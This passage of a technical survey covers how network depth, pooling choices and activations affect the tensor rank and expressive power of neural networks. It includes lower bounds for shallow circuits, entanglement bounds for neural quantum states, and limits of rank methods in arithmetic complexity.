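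If we round both exponents to −1, the part of the loss that depends on shape is a/d + b/L for constants a and b. With Ld² fixed, it is smallest when d = (a/2b)L, so width and depth should grow in proportion. Starting from the recommended 80 layers of width 13,500 at 175 billion parameters, this rule gives about 143 layers of width 24,100 at 1 trillion, compared with 95 layers of width 30,100 from the fitted line. According to *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025), people commonly scale width and depth in proportion, although they could not show from existing theory that this makes the best use of computing power.

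Liu and colleagues also found that most middle layers of the language model Pythia-410m changed a token's vector by similar small angles, and that successive changes were only weakly related. Across models of different depths, the average change per layer was roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers. Small networks that learned to imitate a deeper network with random, unrelated layers showed the same pattern, and their loss was also roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers. They infer that most layers in language models make similar estimates whose errors partly cancel. They cannot exclude other mechanisms, and they note that groups of layers may still have different functions.

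*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) gives evidence for the same conclusion. Interventions on trained models showed that layers in the second half do not build further on the intermediate results of earlier layers. Harder inputs did not lead to deeper processing. Layers at the same relative position in a shallow and a deep model corresponded best, which suggests that the deeper model spreads the same kind of computation over more layers.

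These findings weaken the link between separation rank and performance. The rank grows quickly with depth because each layer can multiply the results of the previous ones, whereas averaging does not require these repeated multiplications. A trained network can still have a very high rank, since rank counts even tiny singular values, but its performance may depend little on that rank.

### State-space layers

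Selective state-space layers, the core of the Mamba architecture, are an alternative to attention for long sequences. They update a state one input at a time, like a recurrent network, and each input determines how much of the old state remains. *On the Expressivity of Selective State-Space Layers* (Cohen-Karlik, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) compares them with attention by polynomial degree instead of rank.

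They replace the exponential functions in the state-space layer with polynomials and remove the softmax from attention. With one number per input, the output of a state-space layer after N inputs contains the term

x₁² · x₂ · x₃ ⋯ x_(N−1) · x_N²,

which has degree N + 2. (The paper gives N + 3, but the difference does not affect the argument.) An attention layer has degree 3 and L layers have degree 3^L, so attention needs a number of layers that grows with the logarithm of N. For N = 1,000, it needs at least seven layers to match a single state-space layer.

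Cohen-Karlik and colleagues also prove that four Mamba layers with enough channels can compute any polynomial of bounded degree, given suitable padding and position information. The theorem sets no limit on the number of channels, so it does not show that a small network is enough. The degree argument does not apply to softmax attention, whose output is not a polynomial.

A high degree also does not imply a high separation rank. The term above has rank 1 on every cut because it is a single product. The full output of this one-number state-space layer has rank at most 2 on the cut between the first and second halves of the sequence, because the terms that start in the first half all share the same factor from the second half, and the other terms depend only on the second half. A one-number attention layer, whose degree is only 3, has the same bound on this cut.

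*RNN as Linear Transformer* (Yang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares the two architectures by the rank of the matrix of weights that a layer uses to mix positions for a given input. The rows and columns of this matrix correspond to positions in the sequence, so its rank is not the separation rank of the network's function and does not give the kind of lower bound on network size described above.

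## Replacing products by ReLU, max pooling or other nonlinearities

Most networks in use apply an activation such as ReLU and then pool by taking an average or a maximum instead of a product. The proof of the lower bound for product pooling uses the facts that every channel of the shallow circuit contributes rank at most 1 and that pooling in the deep circuit multiplies ranks. With other operations, a single channel can have a high rank and pooling can lower the rank, so both parts of the proof need new arguments.

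### The generalized Kronecker product

Cohen and Shashua replace multiplication by a function g(a, b), which applies the activation to two numbers and then pools them:

- Product pooling without an activation: g(a, b) = a·b
- ReLU with max pooling: g(a, b) = max(a, b, 0)
- ReLU with average pooling: g(a, b) = max(a, 0) + max(b, 0)

The last formula is a sum instead of an average, but rescaling the next layer's weights corrects for this. In all three cases the order of pooling does not affect the result, so the earlier formulas for the shallow and deep networks still give the grid tensor if we replace every multiplication in the tensor product with g. In matrix form, the generalized Kronecker product of B and C replaces each entry b of B with a block of entries g(b, c), where c runs over the entries of C.

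No formula gives the rank of this product from the ranks of B and C. For ReLU with max pooling, it can be higher or lower than the product of the two ranks:

- If B is the column with entries 0 and 1, and C is the row with the same entries, both have rank 1. The result has rows (0, 1) and (1, 1), so its rank is 2. With the entries 1, 2, …, M instead, the rank is M.
- If B and C are both −I, where I is the 2×2 identity, they have rank 2 and no positive entries. The result is the zero matrix, with rank 0.

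For max pooling without ReLU, the rank is at least the smaller of the ranks of B and C, because the result always contains a copy of B or C. With ReLU, the rank can fall below this bound.

### Average pooling

With average pooling, the shallow network's output is a sum of functions of single patches, so the network cannot compute x₁x₂. On any cut, that sum is a function of the row inputs plus a function of the column inputs, so its rank is at most 2, however many channels the network has.

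The deep network can combine patches within each half of the input, because it applies ReLU to sums from several patches. But its last pooling still adds a function of the first half to a function of the second half, so with four inputs it cannot compute x₁x₃. Cohen and Shashua show that its matrix on the odd–even cut has rank at most 2·M^(N/4). For N = 16 and M = 10, this bound is 20,000, whereas a typical matrix of the same size has rank 10^8. Neither network is universal, so we would learn little about depth by asking how many channels the shallow one needs.

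Larger filters do not necessarily solve the problem. If each filter in the shallow network covers q locations instead of one, the output is a sum of N functions of q patches each, so the CP rank of the grid tensor is at most N·M^(q − 1). Almost all tensors have CP rank at least M^(N/2), so for a 32×32 image with one patch per pixel and M = 100, even a 22×22 filter is too small. A filter that covers the whole image turns the network into an ordinary fully connected one, in which every hidden unit receives every input. Cohen and Shashua prove that, with M^N hidden units, this network can produce any grid tensor.

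With max pooling, the shallow network is still universal if covering templates exist. One channel can equal 0 on a single chosen sequence of templates and 1 on all others. Subtracting it from a constant channel leaves a 1 at the chosen entry of the grid tensor and 0 everywhere else. Two channels per entry, or 2·M^N in total, are therefore enough to build any grid tensor.

### A lower bound for max pooling

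The next question is whether the deep network with ReLU and max pooling can still produce a matrix of high rank. Cohen and Shashua give explicit weights. Let r be the smaller of r₀ and M, and choose templates for which the matrix F is invertible:

1. The first convolution gives channel γ the value 0 on template γ and 1 on every other template, for γ = 1, …, r.
2. After the first pooling, channel γ is 0 for a pair of patches if both are template γ, and 1 otherwise.
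3. The second convolution adds the channels. The sum is r − 1 if the two patches are the same template, out of the first r, and r otherwise.
4. The remaining layers take the maximum over all pairs. The output is r − 1 if every pair matches in this way, and r if any pair does not.

For N = 4 and M = r = 2, the matrix on the odd–even cut has the rows

- (1, 2, 2, 2)
- (2, 1, 2, 2)
- (2, 2, 1, 2)
- (2, 2, 2, 1)

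Its determinant is −7, so its rank is 4. In general, the matrix's entries are all r except for r^(N/2) diagonal entries, which are r − 1. Its rank is at least r^(N/2), which is the rank for product pooling.

The shallow network's bound is weaker than before because one channel can have rank above 1. Each row of a channel's matrix depends only on the largest of N/2 numbers, one for each row input. Each of these numbers can take M values, so there are at most MN/2 different row maxima, and rows with the same maximum are identical. One channel therefore has rank at most MN/2, and Z channels have rank at most Z·MN/2. To compute the deep network's function, the shallow one needs at least

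min(r₀, M)^(N/2) · 2/(MN)

channels. For N = 16 and M = r₀ = 10, this is 1.25 million, compared with 10^8 for product pooling. The extra factor matters little when N is large, but for N = 4 and M = 2 the bound is only one channel.

The function that proves the bound is also easy to approximate on average. For N = 16 and M = r = 10, it equals 9 on one in 10^8 sequences of templates and 10 on all the others, so a single constant channel matches it on all but those few sequences. The singular-value bound still rules out arbitrarily good approximation by a small shallow network.

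### Why "almost all weights" fails

The earlier proof for almost all weights relied on the minors being polynomials in the weights. With ReLU or max, the minors are piecewise polynomial, so a minor can be nonzero in one region of the weight space and zero throughout another.

Cohen and Shashua describe a region of weight space where a deep network with max pooling has no advantage over a shallow one. Suppose the first convolution's weights make every channel close to 1 at odd-numbered locations and close to 0 at even-numbered ones, whatever the input. The maximum of each pair then comes from the odd-numbered patch. If later convolutions repeat the pattern, the left value in each pair is always larger, and the output depends only on patch 1. A shallow network can compute this function with a single channel. Small changes to the weights do not change which value is larger, so the region has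 positive volume. If we draw the deep network's weights from a distribution that covers the whole space, there is a positive probability that depth gives no advantage.

An even simpler region contains the weights for which every output of the first convolution is negative on all templates. ReLU then sets these outputs to 0, so the network computes the zero function on the grid.

With ReLU and max pooling, depth efficiency exists but is not complete, even when weights are shared across locations and odd and even locations can no longer behave differently. Suppose that every channel is positive and increases with the template's number, and that all later weights are positive. The output then depends only on the highest-numbered template in the input, so one shallow channel can also compute it. The lower bound also holds with sharing, because its explicit weights are the same at every location.

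Cohen and Shashua also compared networks of different types, to test whether this result only reflects a stronger shallow network. For almost all weights of a deep circuit with product pooling, a shallow network with ReLU and max pooling needs at least min(r₀, M)^(N/2) · 2/(MN) channels to match it. In the opposite comparison, a shallow product circuit still needs only one channel to match any deep ReLU network in some set of positive volume. They therefore conjectured that arithmetic circuits might outperform ReLU networks, which remained the usual choice, once better training methods existed.

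### How often the rank is high

A set of positive volume can still be very small, so Cohen and Shashua ran simulations to see how often the rank is high. They simulated deep networks with ReLU and max pooling for N = 8 and M = 3, setting F to the identity matrix and drawing all other weights uniformly between −1 and 1. The matrix on the odd–even cut has 81 rows, so its rank is at most 81. They ran 1,000 trials each with 2, 4 and 8 channels in every hidden layer. As the number of channels increased, the ranks moved towards 81.

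Cohen and Shashua give a partial explanation. At each location, the channels are independent random draws, so the highest rank among them tends to rise with the number of channels. The next convolution takes a random weighted sum, whose rank is at least this highest rank with probability 1. High ranks can therefore accumulate from layer to layer if pooling raises them often enough. A proof would need to establish how often pooling raises them, which they leave open.

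The simulation measures rank, which here implies only a small difference in network size. The bound above limits each channel of the shallow ReLU network to rank MN/2 = 12, so even a matrix of rank 81 proves only that the network needs at least seven channels. The difference would become substantial only if the same pattern held in larger networks.

### Units that see all the inputs

In every shallow network with a lower bound so far, each nonlinearity before pooling acts on a single patch. An ordinary hidden unit instead adds up all its inputs before applying the activation, which changes the result completely.

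The function to compute is whether two n-bit numbers, a and b, are equal. This is the earlier function EQUAL with 2n input bits. With a for the rows and b for the columns, its matrix is the identity, of rank 2^n. The difference t = a − b is a weighted sum of the input bits, with weights 1, 2, 4, …, 2^(n − 1) for a and the same weights with a minus sign for b. The output is

ReLU(t + 1) − 2·ReLU(t) + ReLU(t − 1).

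This is a tent function, which rises from 0 at t = −1 to 1 at t = 0 and falls back to 0 at t = 1. It equals 1 if the two numbers are equal and 0 if they are different integers, so three hidden units are enough for any n. *Bound on entanglement in neural quantum states* (Paul, 2025) uses the same combination of ReLUs for a different function, discussed below.

Even one such unit can have an enormous rank. The matrix of ReLU(a − b) is zero on and above the diagonal and nonzero everywhere below it, so its rank is 2^n − 1. This rules out any argument that bounds the rank by a small multiple of the number of units. For two 20-bit numbers, networks with one hidden layer compare as follows:

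| Hidden layer | Channels or units needed |
|---|---|
| Product pooling | 1,048,576 |
| ReLU with max pooling | at least 26,215 |
| ReLU with average pooling | impossible at any size |
| ReLU units that see all the inputs | 3 |

In the first three rows, each bit is a separate patch, so N = 40 and M = 2. A large lower bound may therefore come from the restriction to one patch at a time rather than from the lack of depth.

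The largest weight in the three units is 524,288 for 20-bit numbers and doubles with each additional bit. Double-precision numbers represent all integers exactly only up to 2^53, so the calculation can fail for 64-bit numbers. Dividing the input weights by 2^n keeps the sums small, but the output weights must then be 2^n times larger. Some part of the network must be exponentially precise because the network distinguishes exponentially many values of one sum.

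A second hidden layer avoids the large weights. For each pair of bits, ReLU(aᵢ − bᵢ) + ReLU(bᵢ − aᵢ) is 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree. The sum of these values is the number m of mismatches, and ReLU(1 − m) is 1 only if there are none. This takes 2n + 1 units, or 41 for 20-bit numbers, with all weights equal to 1 or −1.

Lower-bound proofs for fully connected ReLU networks often use a measure other than rank. Cohen and Shashua cite one result that is proved by counting how often a function oscillates. Some functions that a network with about k³ layers of constant width can compute require at least on the order of 2^k units in a network with k layers. The proof does not depend on splitting the inputs into two groups, and the bound holds however large the weights are.

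### Smooth activations and limited weights

Paul shows what limiting the weights can achieve for a neural quantum state, in which a network represents the state of n spins, particles that each take one of two values. Given a configuration of the spins, the network outputs the corresponding number in the state.

Let the network have k units with a nonlinear activation, arranged in any number of layers. Under conditions on the activations and weights, Paul proves that the entanglement entropy on any cut is at most on the order of k·log n. The proof has four steps:

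1. **Reduce the inputs to a few sums.** The first nonlinear unit depends on one weighted sum of the spins. Each later unit depends on earlier units and at most one new weighted sum, and the output may add one more. The network's output is therefore a function G of at most k + 1 sums, whatever its architecture.
2. **Approximate G by a polynomial.** Paul assumes that G is smooth enough for the error to shrink exponentially with the degree d in each variable. The state has 2^n entries, so the error must be exponentially small in n. A degree proportional to n achieves this.
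3. **Bound the polynomial's rank.** Each sum is a part from the row spins plus a part from the column spins. Expanding the powers of these sums gives products of a row function and a column function. With μ sums, there are at most ((d + 1)(d + 2)/2)^μ such products, so the entropy is at most the logarithm of this number.
4. **Return to the network.** The polynomial's state is so close to the network's state that their entropies differ by at most a constant.

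As a rough example, suppose there are n = 1,000 spins and one nonlinear unit, and that degree 1,000 is enough. With two sums, the formula in step 3 gives an entropy of at most about 26, while the largest possible entropy between two halves of the spins is 347.

If the entropy is proportional to n, which physicists call a volume law, the network needs at least on the order of n/log n nonlinear units under these assumptions. This lower bound on network size uses entropy instead of exact rank. The network's own matrix may have full rank because of many tiny singular values, which step 2 removes.

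The assumptions are essential. G must extend to an analytic function on complex numbers near the real range of its inputs, and both the size of this function and the range of the sums must have bounds independent of n. Activations such as tanh and softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, can satisfy these conditions if the weights do not grow too much. The tent function in the equality example violates them, and the equality state has the maximum entropy, n·ln 2 for two n-bit numbers, with only three nonlinear units. Replacing the ReLUs by smooth functions would still violate the assumptions, because after we rescale the sums to a fixed range, G would have to change from 1 to 0 over a distance of about 2^(−n).

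ReLU also falls outside the theorem because it has a corner. Near a corner, the error of the best degree-d polynomial approximation shrinks only as 1/d, so an error as small as 2^(−n) would require a degree exponential in n. Paul found similar entropy growth for ReLU and smooth activations in simulations of 22 spins with a single nonlinear unit, and suggests that the theorem may extend to ReLU. The equality example shows that any such extension must also limit the weights. The simulations would not reveal this exception because random weights are very unlikely to form the sequence 1, 2, 4, ….

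### The same tent with smaller weights

Paul's example of the tent function shows how much the weights matter. Given the sum of n spins, each 1 or −1, the tent outputs 1 if half the spins are 1 and 0 otherwise. Physicists call the normalized function the Dicke state. All the weights are 1, so if the spins are split into two halves, each half affects the output only through its sum.

For n = 40, the sum of 20 spins can take 21 values, so the rank between the two halves is 21 and the entropy is about 1.9. The equality function also has 40 inputs and uses the same three ReLUs. Only the input weights differ, but its rank is 1,048,576 and its entropy is 13.9.

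For large n, the Dicke state's entropy between two halves grows as ½·ln n, so no general bound for a fixed number of nonlinear units can grow more slowly than log n. This state does not meet the theorem's conditions either, because the sum of n spins does not stay within a fixed range. But the sum takes only n + 1 values, so a polynomial of degree n reproduces the state exactly, which is enough for the rank argument. The same approach would require an exponentially high degree for the difference between two n-bit numbers, which takes 2^(n + 1) − 1 values.

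Paul also tested networks with cosine activations on 22 spins. The entropy stayed well below volume law when k was much smaller than n, and appeared to reach it when k was much larger than n. This agrees with the upper bound, although 22 spins are too few to distinguish growth rates with much certainty.

For polynomial activations, we can skip the approximation step. If a fully connected network has width w, l layers and activations of degree h, its output is a polynomial of degree at most h^l in each of w sums. Paul's formula then limits the entropy to about 2wl·ln h when h^l is large. With h = 2, reaching the entropy n·ln 2 requires w·l to be at least about n/2. The product of width and depth also controlled the rank of deep self-attention networks.

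### Polynomial decoders

The bound for polynomial activations counts weighted sums of the inputs. Wang, Paul and Fu (2026), in *Entangling power of neural networks*, instead allow arbitrary functions of the inputs on each side of the cut. One encoder maps the row inputs to K numbers, and another maps the column inputs to K numbers. A decoder then computes the output from these 2K numbers. The decoder must be a polynomial of total degree at most p in each group of K numbers.

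The rank is at most the binomial coefficient C(K + p, p), which is the number of monomials of degree at most p in K variables. We can write the decoder as a sum with one term for each monomial in the row numbers. Each term is the monomial times a function of the column numbers, so it has rank at most 1.

Wang and colleagues also prove a converse. If a matrix has at most C(K + p, p) rows and columns, some encoders and some decoder of degree p reproduce it exactly. They choose the encoders' outputs so that the vectors of monomial values are linearly independent. For each row of the matrix, some polynomial then equals 1 on that row's encoding and 0 on the others, and the same holds for the columns. The decoder is the sum of the products of row and column polynomials, each weighted by the corresponding matrix entry.

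For the equality of two n-bit numbers, the matrix has rank 2^n and 2^n rows, so the smallest possible K is the smallest one for which C(K + p, p) is at least 2^n. With p = 1 the coefficient is K + 1, so K must be 2^n − 1. With p = n, K grows only in proportion to n, at about 0.294n for large n. For n = 20, the values are:

| Degree p of the decoder | Smallest K | C(K + p, p) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,048,575 | 1,048,576 |
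| 2 | 1,447 | 1,049,076 |
| 5 | 39 | 1,086,008 |
| 20 | 8 | 3,108,105 |
| 1,048,575 | 1 | 1,048,576 |

For p = n = 20, seven numbers per side are not enough, because C(27, 20) = 888,030 is below 2^20. The large-n formula gives about six, so it underestimates K at this size.

K is not the size of the whole network. The general decoder in the proof contains the entire matrix as a look-up table, and a polynomial of degree 20 in eight variables per side can have nearly 10^13 coefficients. Wang and colleagues therefore also give a compact decoder for equality. It uses K = n and encodes each bit as 1 or −1. If uᵢ and vᵢ are the encodings of the two numbers' i-th bits, the output is the product of all the factors (1 + uᵢvᵢ)/2, which compare one pair of bits each, as in the earlier sum-product network for EQUAL. Units that square their input can multiply, because

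uv = ((u + v)² − (u − v)²)/4.

A binary tree of such multiplications computes the product with a number of units proportional to n and depth proportional to log n. This network is close to the deep arithmetic circuit, with squaring as its only nonlinearity.

The limit on degree serves the same purpose as the limit on weights in Paul's theorem. If the decoder may use ReLU, K = 1 is enough for equality, because the encoders can output a and b themselves and three ReLUs can compare them. This decoder is not a polynomial, so the binomial bound does not apply.

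### Powers as activations

When a fully connected shallow network uses the activation t^p, CP rank again measures its width, up to a factor that depends on p. Boix-Adsera (2025) proves the upper bound on width in *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM*, which studies whether layers of language models can be approximated by sets of small networks with only a few active at a time. For a polynomial whose terms all have degree p, let B be a tensor of its coefficients, with one additional mode for the output coordinates. If B has CP rank R, a network with activation t^p can compute the polynomial with at most C_p·R hidden units, where C_p depends only on p.

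Each tensor product in B corresponds to a product of p weighted sums of the inputs. The proof rewrites this product as a combination of p-th powers. For p = 2, the formula above for uv uses two squares. For larger p, the proof evaluates p-th powers of several combinations of the weighted sums and solves a linear system to isolate the product.

Conversely, a network with m hidden units has a coefficient tensor of CP rank at most m. Each unit computes (u·x)^p, and its output weights multiply this by a vector w. The unit therefore adds the term w ⊗ u ⊗ … ⊗ u to the coefficient tensor, which is a sum of m such terms.

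However, this tensor is symmetric in its input modes, and the lower bound on width applies only to the symmetric version of the coefficient tensor. For example, the product x₁x₂⋯x₁₀ has the coefficient tensor e₁ ⊗ e₂ ⊗ … ⊗ e₁₀, which has CP rank 1. Its symmetric version spreads the coefficient equally over all orderings of the ten indices. If five modes index the rows of a matrix and the other five index the columns, a row labelled by five distinct variables is nonzero only in the columns labelled by the remaining five. The rank is therefore the number of ways to choose five variables from ten, so the network needs at least 252 units with activation t^10. The standard formula for writing a product as a sum of powers uses 512. The factor C_p can therefore be large, and it matters when the degree grows with the number of inputs.

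### A depth separation for nonlinear networks

We can expand common activations, which are not powers, in polynomials and study each degree separately. Bruna uses this approach for a model with nonlinear activations in every layer. The input is a tensor with L modes of length d, whose d^L entries are independent Gaussians. The first layer removes the first mode by taking weighted sums along it, with the same d weights everywhere, and then applies an activation φ to each sum. The next layer does the same along the second mode, and after L layers a single number remains. For L = 3 and d = 100, the network has a million inputs but only 300 weights.

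In the Hermite expansion, the degree-R part of a hidden unit with weight vector w has as its coefficient tensor a constant times w ⊗ … ⊗ w, with R factors. At every degree, a shallow network with m units therefore has a coefficient tensor of CP rank at most m, and every matricization of that tensor has rank at most m. This restores the upper bound that failed for grid tensors. A single ReLU unit can have very high rank on a grid because infinitely many degrees add up, although each degree contributes only one tensor product.

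The deep network's tensors behave very differently. Suppose the degree-R part is arranged as a matrix, with half of its R copies of the input in the rows and half in the columns. Bruna shows that, under the conditions below, for each whole number s from 0 to (L − 1)·⌊R/2⌋, about d^s of the matrix's singular values have size about d^(−s/2), up to constants and logarithmic factors. The squared singular values for each s add up to roughly a constant, so even the smallest group makes up a substantial share of the squared norm.

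For L = 3, d = 100 and R = 4, the last group contains on the order of 10^8 singular values of about 10^(−4). A shallow network with far fewer than 10^8 units leaves out most of this group, so by the singular-value bound its error does not vanish as d grows.

To bound the error for the whole function, Bruna combines many degrees. Suppose that the parts of degree J and above carry a share of the squared norm that shrinks no faster than J^(−a) for some constant a. Then, for any sufficiently small error ε, a shallow network needs more than

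d^(C·ε^(−1/a))

units to achieve a mean squared error below ε, where C is a constant and d is large. For a fixed error, this is a power of d, not an exponential. The power grows without limit as the permitted error shrinks. The bound holds with high probability if each layer's weight vector is a random unit vector, so it does not depend on one hand-picked setting.

The theorem requires φ to have average 0, average square 1 and nonzero average slope over a standard Gaussian input. It must be smooth, which excludes ReLU, and its high-degree terms must shrink slowly, which excludes polynomials. Bruna also assumes that the leading contributions to each group of singular values do not cancel. The argument with minors proved that such cancellation is exceptional for product pooling, but here its absence remains an assumption, which Bruna argues fails only for special activations.

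In the same model, Bruna proves that gradient descent can recover the layers' weight vectors from about d^(L − 1) examples, up to logarithmic factors, if it starts from a favourable point. The probability of such a start does not shrink to zero as d grows. In this result, gradient descent trains all layers at once to maximize the correlation between the network's output and the target. The proof does not extend to the usual squared error when there are more than two layers.

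## How large a lower bound the method can give

A matricization's rank is at most M^k, where k is the number of modes in the smaller group. This limit is largest, at M^(N/2), when the N modes are split equally, so matricization cannot prove that a shallow circuit needs more than M^(N/2) channels.

Most tensors have a much higher CP rank, which we can see by counting parameters. A product of N vectors of length M has N(M − 1) + 1 free parameters: M − 1 for the direction of each vector and one for the overall size. A sum of Z products has at most Z times as many. If this is less than M^N, such sums form a set of measure zero among all tensors. Almost all tensors therefore have CP rank at least

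M^N / (N(M − 1) + 1),

which is close to M^N/(NM) when M is large. For N = 8 and M = 10, this is 1,369,864, while the highest possible matricization rank is 10,000.

### What the ceiling costs

Despite its ceiling, the method often gives the exact CP rank for the original deep circuit. Suppose N = 8, M = 10, and the first hidden layer has r₀ = 10 channels. After the first pooling, each of the four pairs of patches has ten tensor products, one per channel. The later layers only add channels and multiply different pairs, so the coefficient tensor is a weighted sum of at most 10⁴ products, one for each way of choosing a channel for every pair. A shallow circuit with 10,000 channels can therefore compute the function, and for almost all weights of the deep circuit it needs that many. In general, if r₀ is at most M, the CP rank is exactly r₀^(N/2) for almost all weights.

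The limit on the matricization bound matters when the deep circuit is wider. With N = 4, M = 10 and 100 channels in both hidden layers, the deep circuit can produce every coefficient tensor. Almost all of these tensors have CP rank at least 271, so for almost all weights of the deep circuit, an equivalent shallow circuit needs at least 271 channels, but matricization gives a lower bound of at most 100.

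A cut also cannot distinguish two architectures by rank if both reach full rank on it. For example, a deep circuit and a recurrent network with N = 8 and M = r = 10 both reach the full rank of 10,000 on the odd–even cut, so distinguishing them requires another cut. A shallow circuit with M^(N/2) channels has full rank on every cut for almost all weights, so no cut can show that another architecture exceeds the rank of a shallow circuit of this size.

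### Where rank gives the exact size

For a tensor train, matricization gives an exact answer. Put the first t modes in the rows and the rest in the columns. The rank of this matrix is the smallest possible number of state entries after t inputs:

1. As with the one-layer recurrent network, the rank is at most the number of state entries.
2. Conversely, choose a basis of the matrix's row space and let the state be the coordinates of the row for the inputs read so far. Reading another input selects part of that row, which is a linear operation, so we can continue the same way at every step.

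Nisan proved the circuit version of this result in 1991, for polynomials whose variables do not commute, so that xy and yx are different. His model is the algebraic branching program, a layered graph with a source and a target. Each edge is labeled with a linear expression in the variables. The program multiplies the labels along each path from source to target and adds the products.

*Lower Bounds for Arithmetic Circuits via the Hankel Matrix* (Fijalkow, Lagarde and colleagues, 2021) describes Nisan's matrix, which has a row for every monomial u and a column for every monomial v. The entry in row u and column v is the coefficient of the product uv in the polynomial. If all terms of the polynomial have the same degree, the matrix's rank equals the number of vertices in the smallest program that computes it. These vertices correspond to the state entries of a tensor train, counted across all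 steps.

For example, (xx + yy)(xx + yy) has the coefficient tensor I ⊗ I. Cutting its terms after 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 letters gives matrices of rank 1, 2, 1, 2 and 1. These ranks add up to 7, so the smallest program has seven vertices. When the terms have eight letters drawn from ten variables, no polynomial needs a program with more than 12,222 vertices. The sum of all words whose first half equals their second half needs exactly that many.

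In 1974, Fliess proved a related theorem about weighted automata, which are tensor trains that use the same matrices at every step and accept sequences of any length. The size of the smallest weighted automaton that computes a given function is again the rank of a matrix, now with rows and columns for words of all lengths. The earlier recurrent network with shared weights, which checks that d₁ = d₂, d₃ = d₄ and so on, had M + 1 state entries. Its matrix has rank M + 1, so no smaller network of this kind can perform the check on sequences of every length.

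Fijalkow and colleagues extend the idea from chains to trees by distinguishing (xy)z from x(yz). A monomial is then a binary tree with variables at its leaves, and a context is such a tree with one leaf left empty. The Hankel matrix has a row for each context and a column for each monomial. Each entry is the coefficient of the tree formed by putting the column's monomial in the empty leaf of the row's context. The rank equals the number of addition gates in the smallest circuit, under the convention that circuits have an addition gate between any two multiplications and after each input.

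With the brackets as written, (xx + yy)(xx + yy) has a Hankel matrix of rank 4. The circuit needs four gates, one each for x, y, xx + yy and the output. It is smaller than the seven-vertex program because it computes xx + yy once and uses it twice, much as a convolutional network shares its weights.

If the brackets do not matter, the rank no longer gives the exact size. A circuit can compute 2xyz as 3(xy)z − x(yz), so a lower bound has to cover every way of dividing the coefficients among the bracketings. Fijalkow and colleagues prove super-polynomial lower bounds for non-commuting variables when the circuit uses at most 2^(d^(1 − ε)) different bracketings, where d is the degree and ε is any fixed positive number. The total number of possible bracketings is exponential in d.

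### Why CP rank is hard to replace

CP rank has no comparable description in terms of matrix ranks. Håstad proved in 1990 that computing it is NP-complete even for tensors of order 3, as Efremenko, Garg and colleagues (2017) note in *Barriers for Rank Methods in Arithmetic Complexity*. Unless P = NP, no efficiently computable quantity can equal the CP rank of every tensor. A special argument can still give the CP rank of a particular tensor.

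Larger lower bounds on CP rank have been hard to prove for explicit tensors, meaning those given by a simple rule instead of by random choice. It is easy to construct an explicit tensor with a CP rank of M^⌊N/2⌋, but according to Efremenko and colleagues, the best general bound in 2017 was only about twice as high. For N = 8 and M = 10, that bound is just under 20,000, while almost all tensors have a CP rank of more than 1.3 million. For tensors of order 3, the best bound was about 3M.

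Raz showed in 2010 that a much stronger bound would imply that some explicit polynomial has no formula of polynomial size, where a formula is an arithmetic circuit that uses each intermediate result only once. The proof requires an explicit tensor with CP rank M^(N(1 − o(1))), where o(1) stands for a quantity that shrinks to zero, and N must grow without limit but no faster than log M/log log M. This condition on N excludes most of the networks considered so far. With logarithms to base 2, M = 65,536 allows N to be at most 4, whereas an image network may have N = 1,000 patches and M = 10 representation functions.

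### A barrier for rank methods

Any linear map L from tensors to matrices can prove a lower bound on CP rank, and matricization is one example. If L turns every product of N vectors into a matrix of rank at most ρ, it turns a sum of Z products into a matrix of rank at most Zρ. A tensor A therefore has CP rank at least rank(L(A))/ρ. For matricization, ρ = 1.

Other maps can do better. Divide a 3×3×3 tensor into three 3×3 matrices A₁, A₂ and A₃ by the value of its first index, and arrange them in a 9×9 matrix:

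| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A₃ | −A₂ |
| −A₃ | 0 | A₁ |
| A₂ | −A₁ | 0 |

A single product of vectors gives a matrix of rank at most 2, so ρ = 2. Let A₁ be the identity, A₂ the diagonal matrix with entries 0, 1 and 2, and A₃ the matrix that shifts three coordinates cyclically. The 9×9 matrix then has rank 9, because A₂A₃ − A₃A₂ is invertible. The CP rank is therefore at least 9/2, and so at least 5, while no matricization can give a lower bound above 3.

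Efremenko and colleagues call all bounds of this type rank methods. The matrices may be as large as we like, and L need not have a simple description. The class includes the partial derivatives that Nisan and Wigderson used. Efremenko and colleagues prove that none of these methods can show a CP rank above

2^N · M^⌊N/2⌋.

For order 3, this is 8M. The proof shows that any L with low rank on single products has fairly low rank on all tensors:

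1. Apply L to a product of N vectors whose entries are variables. The result is a matrix of polynomials, and each term contains one variable from every vector.
2. Any choice of numbers for the variables gives rank at most ρ. The matrix of polynomials therefore also has rank at most ρ, since a nonzero minor would be nonzero for some choice of numbers.
3. The matrix is then a sum of ρ columns times rows, but their entries may be fractions of polynomials. With at most 2^N·ρ terms, we can make all the entries polynomials. Each term then takes its column's variables from some of the N vectors and its row's variables from the others.
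4. In every term, the column or the row involves at most ⌊N/2⌋ of the vectors. It is then a combination of at most M^⌊N/2⌋ fixed vectors of numbers, one for each way of choosing the variables.
5. Collect these fixed vectors from all the terms. The list has at most 2^N·ρ·M^⌊N/2⌋ members and is the same for every product. L therefore turns every product into a matrix C + R, where vectors from the list span the columns of C and the rows of R.
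6. Every tensor is a sum of products and L is linear, so every tensor gives a matrix of this form. Its rank is at most the length of the list. Dividing by ρ gives the theorem.

The factor 2^N makes the barrier weak for tensors of high order:

| N | M | Highest matricization rank | Limit for all rank methods | CP rank of almost all tensors is at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 100 | 800 | 3,356 |
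| 8 | 10 | 10,000 | 2.56 million | 1.37 million |
| 8 | 100 | 10⁸ | 2.6 × 10¹⁰ | 1.3 × 10¹³ |
| 16 | 10 | 10⁸ | 6.6 × 10¹² | 6.9 × 10¹³ |
| 20 | 2 | 1,024 | 1.1 billion | 49,933 |

For N = 8 and M = 10, the theorem does not rule out a rank method that proves a lower bound as large as the CP rank of a typical tensor. When N is even and M is at most 4, the theorem rules out nothing, because its limit is at least M^N, the total number of entries. This case includes networks with two representation functions per patch. Matricization still cannot prove a lower bound above M^(N/2) for these networks, but other linear maps might prove much larger ones.

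Efremenko and colleagues prove a similar limit for Waring rank, the smallest number of d-th powers of affine functions needed to write a given polynomial as their linear combination. This is the smallest width of a shallow network with activation t^d and one output that computes the polynomial. With n inputs, no rank method can prove a lower bound on this width above (d + 1)·C(n + ⌊d/2⌋, n). For n = 100 and d = 4, the limit is 25,755, while most polynomials need roughly 45,000 units.

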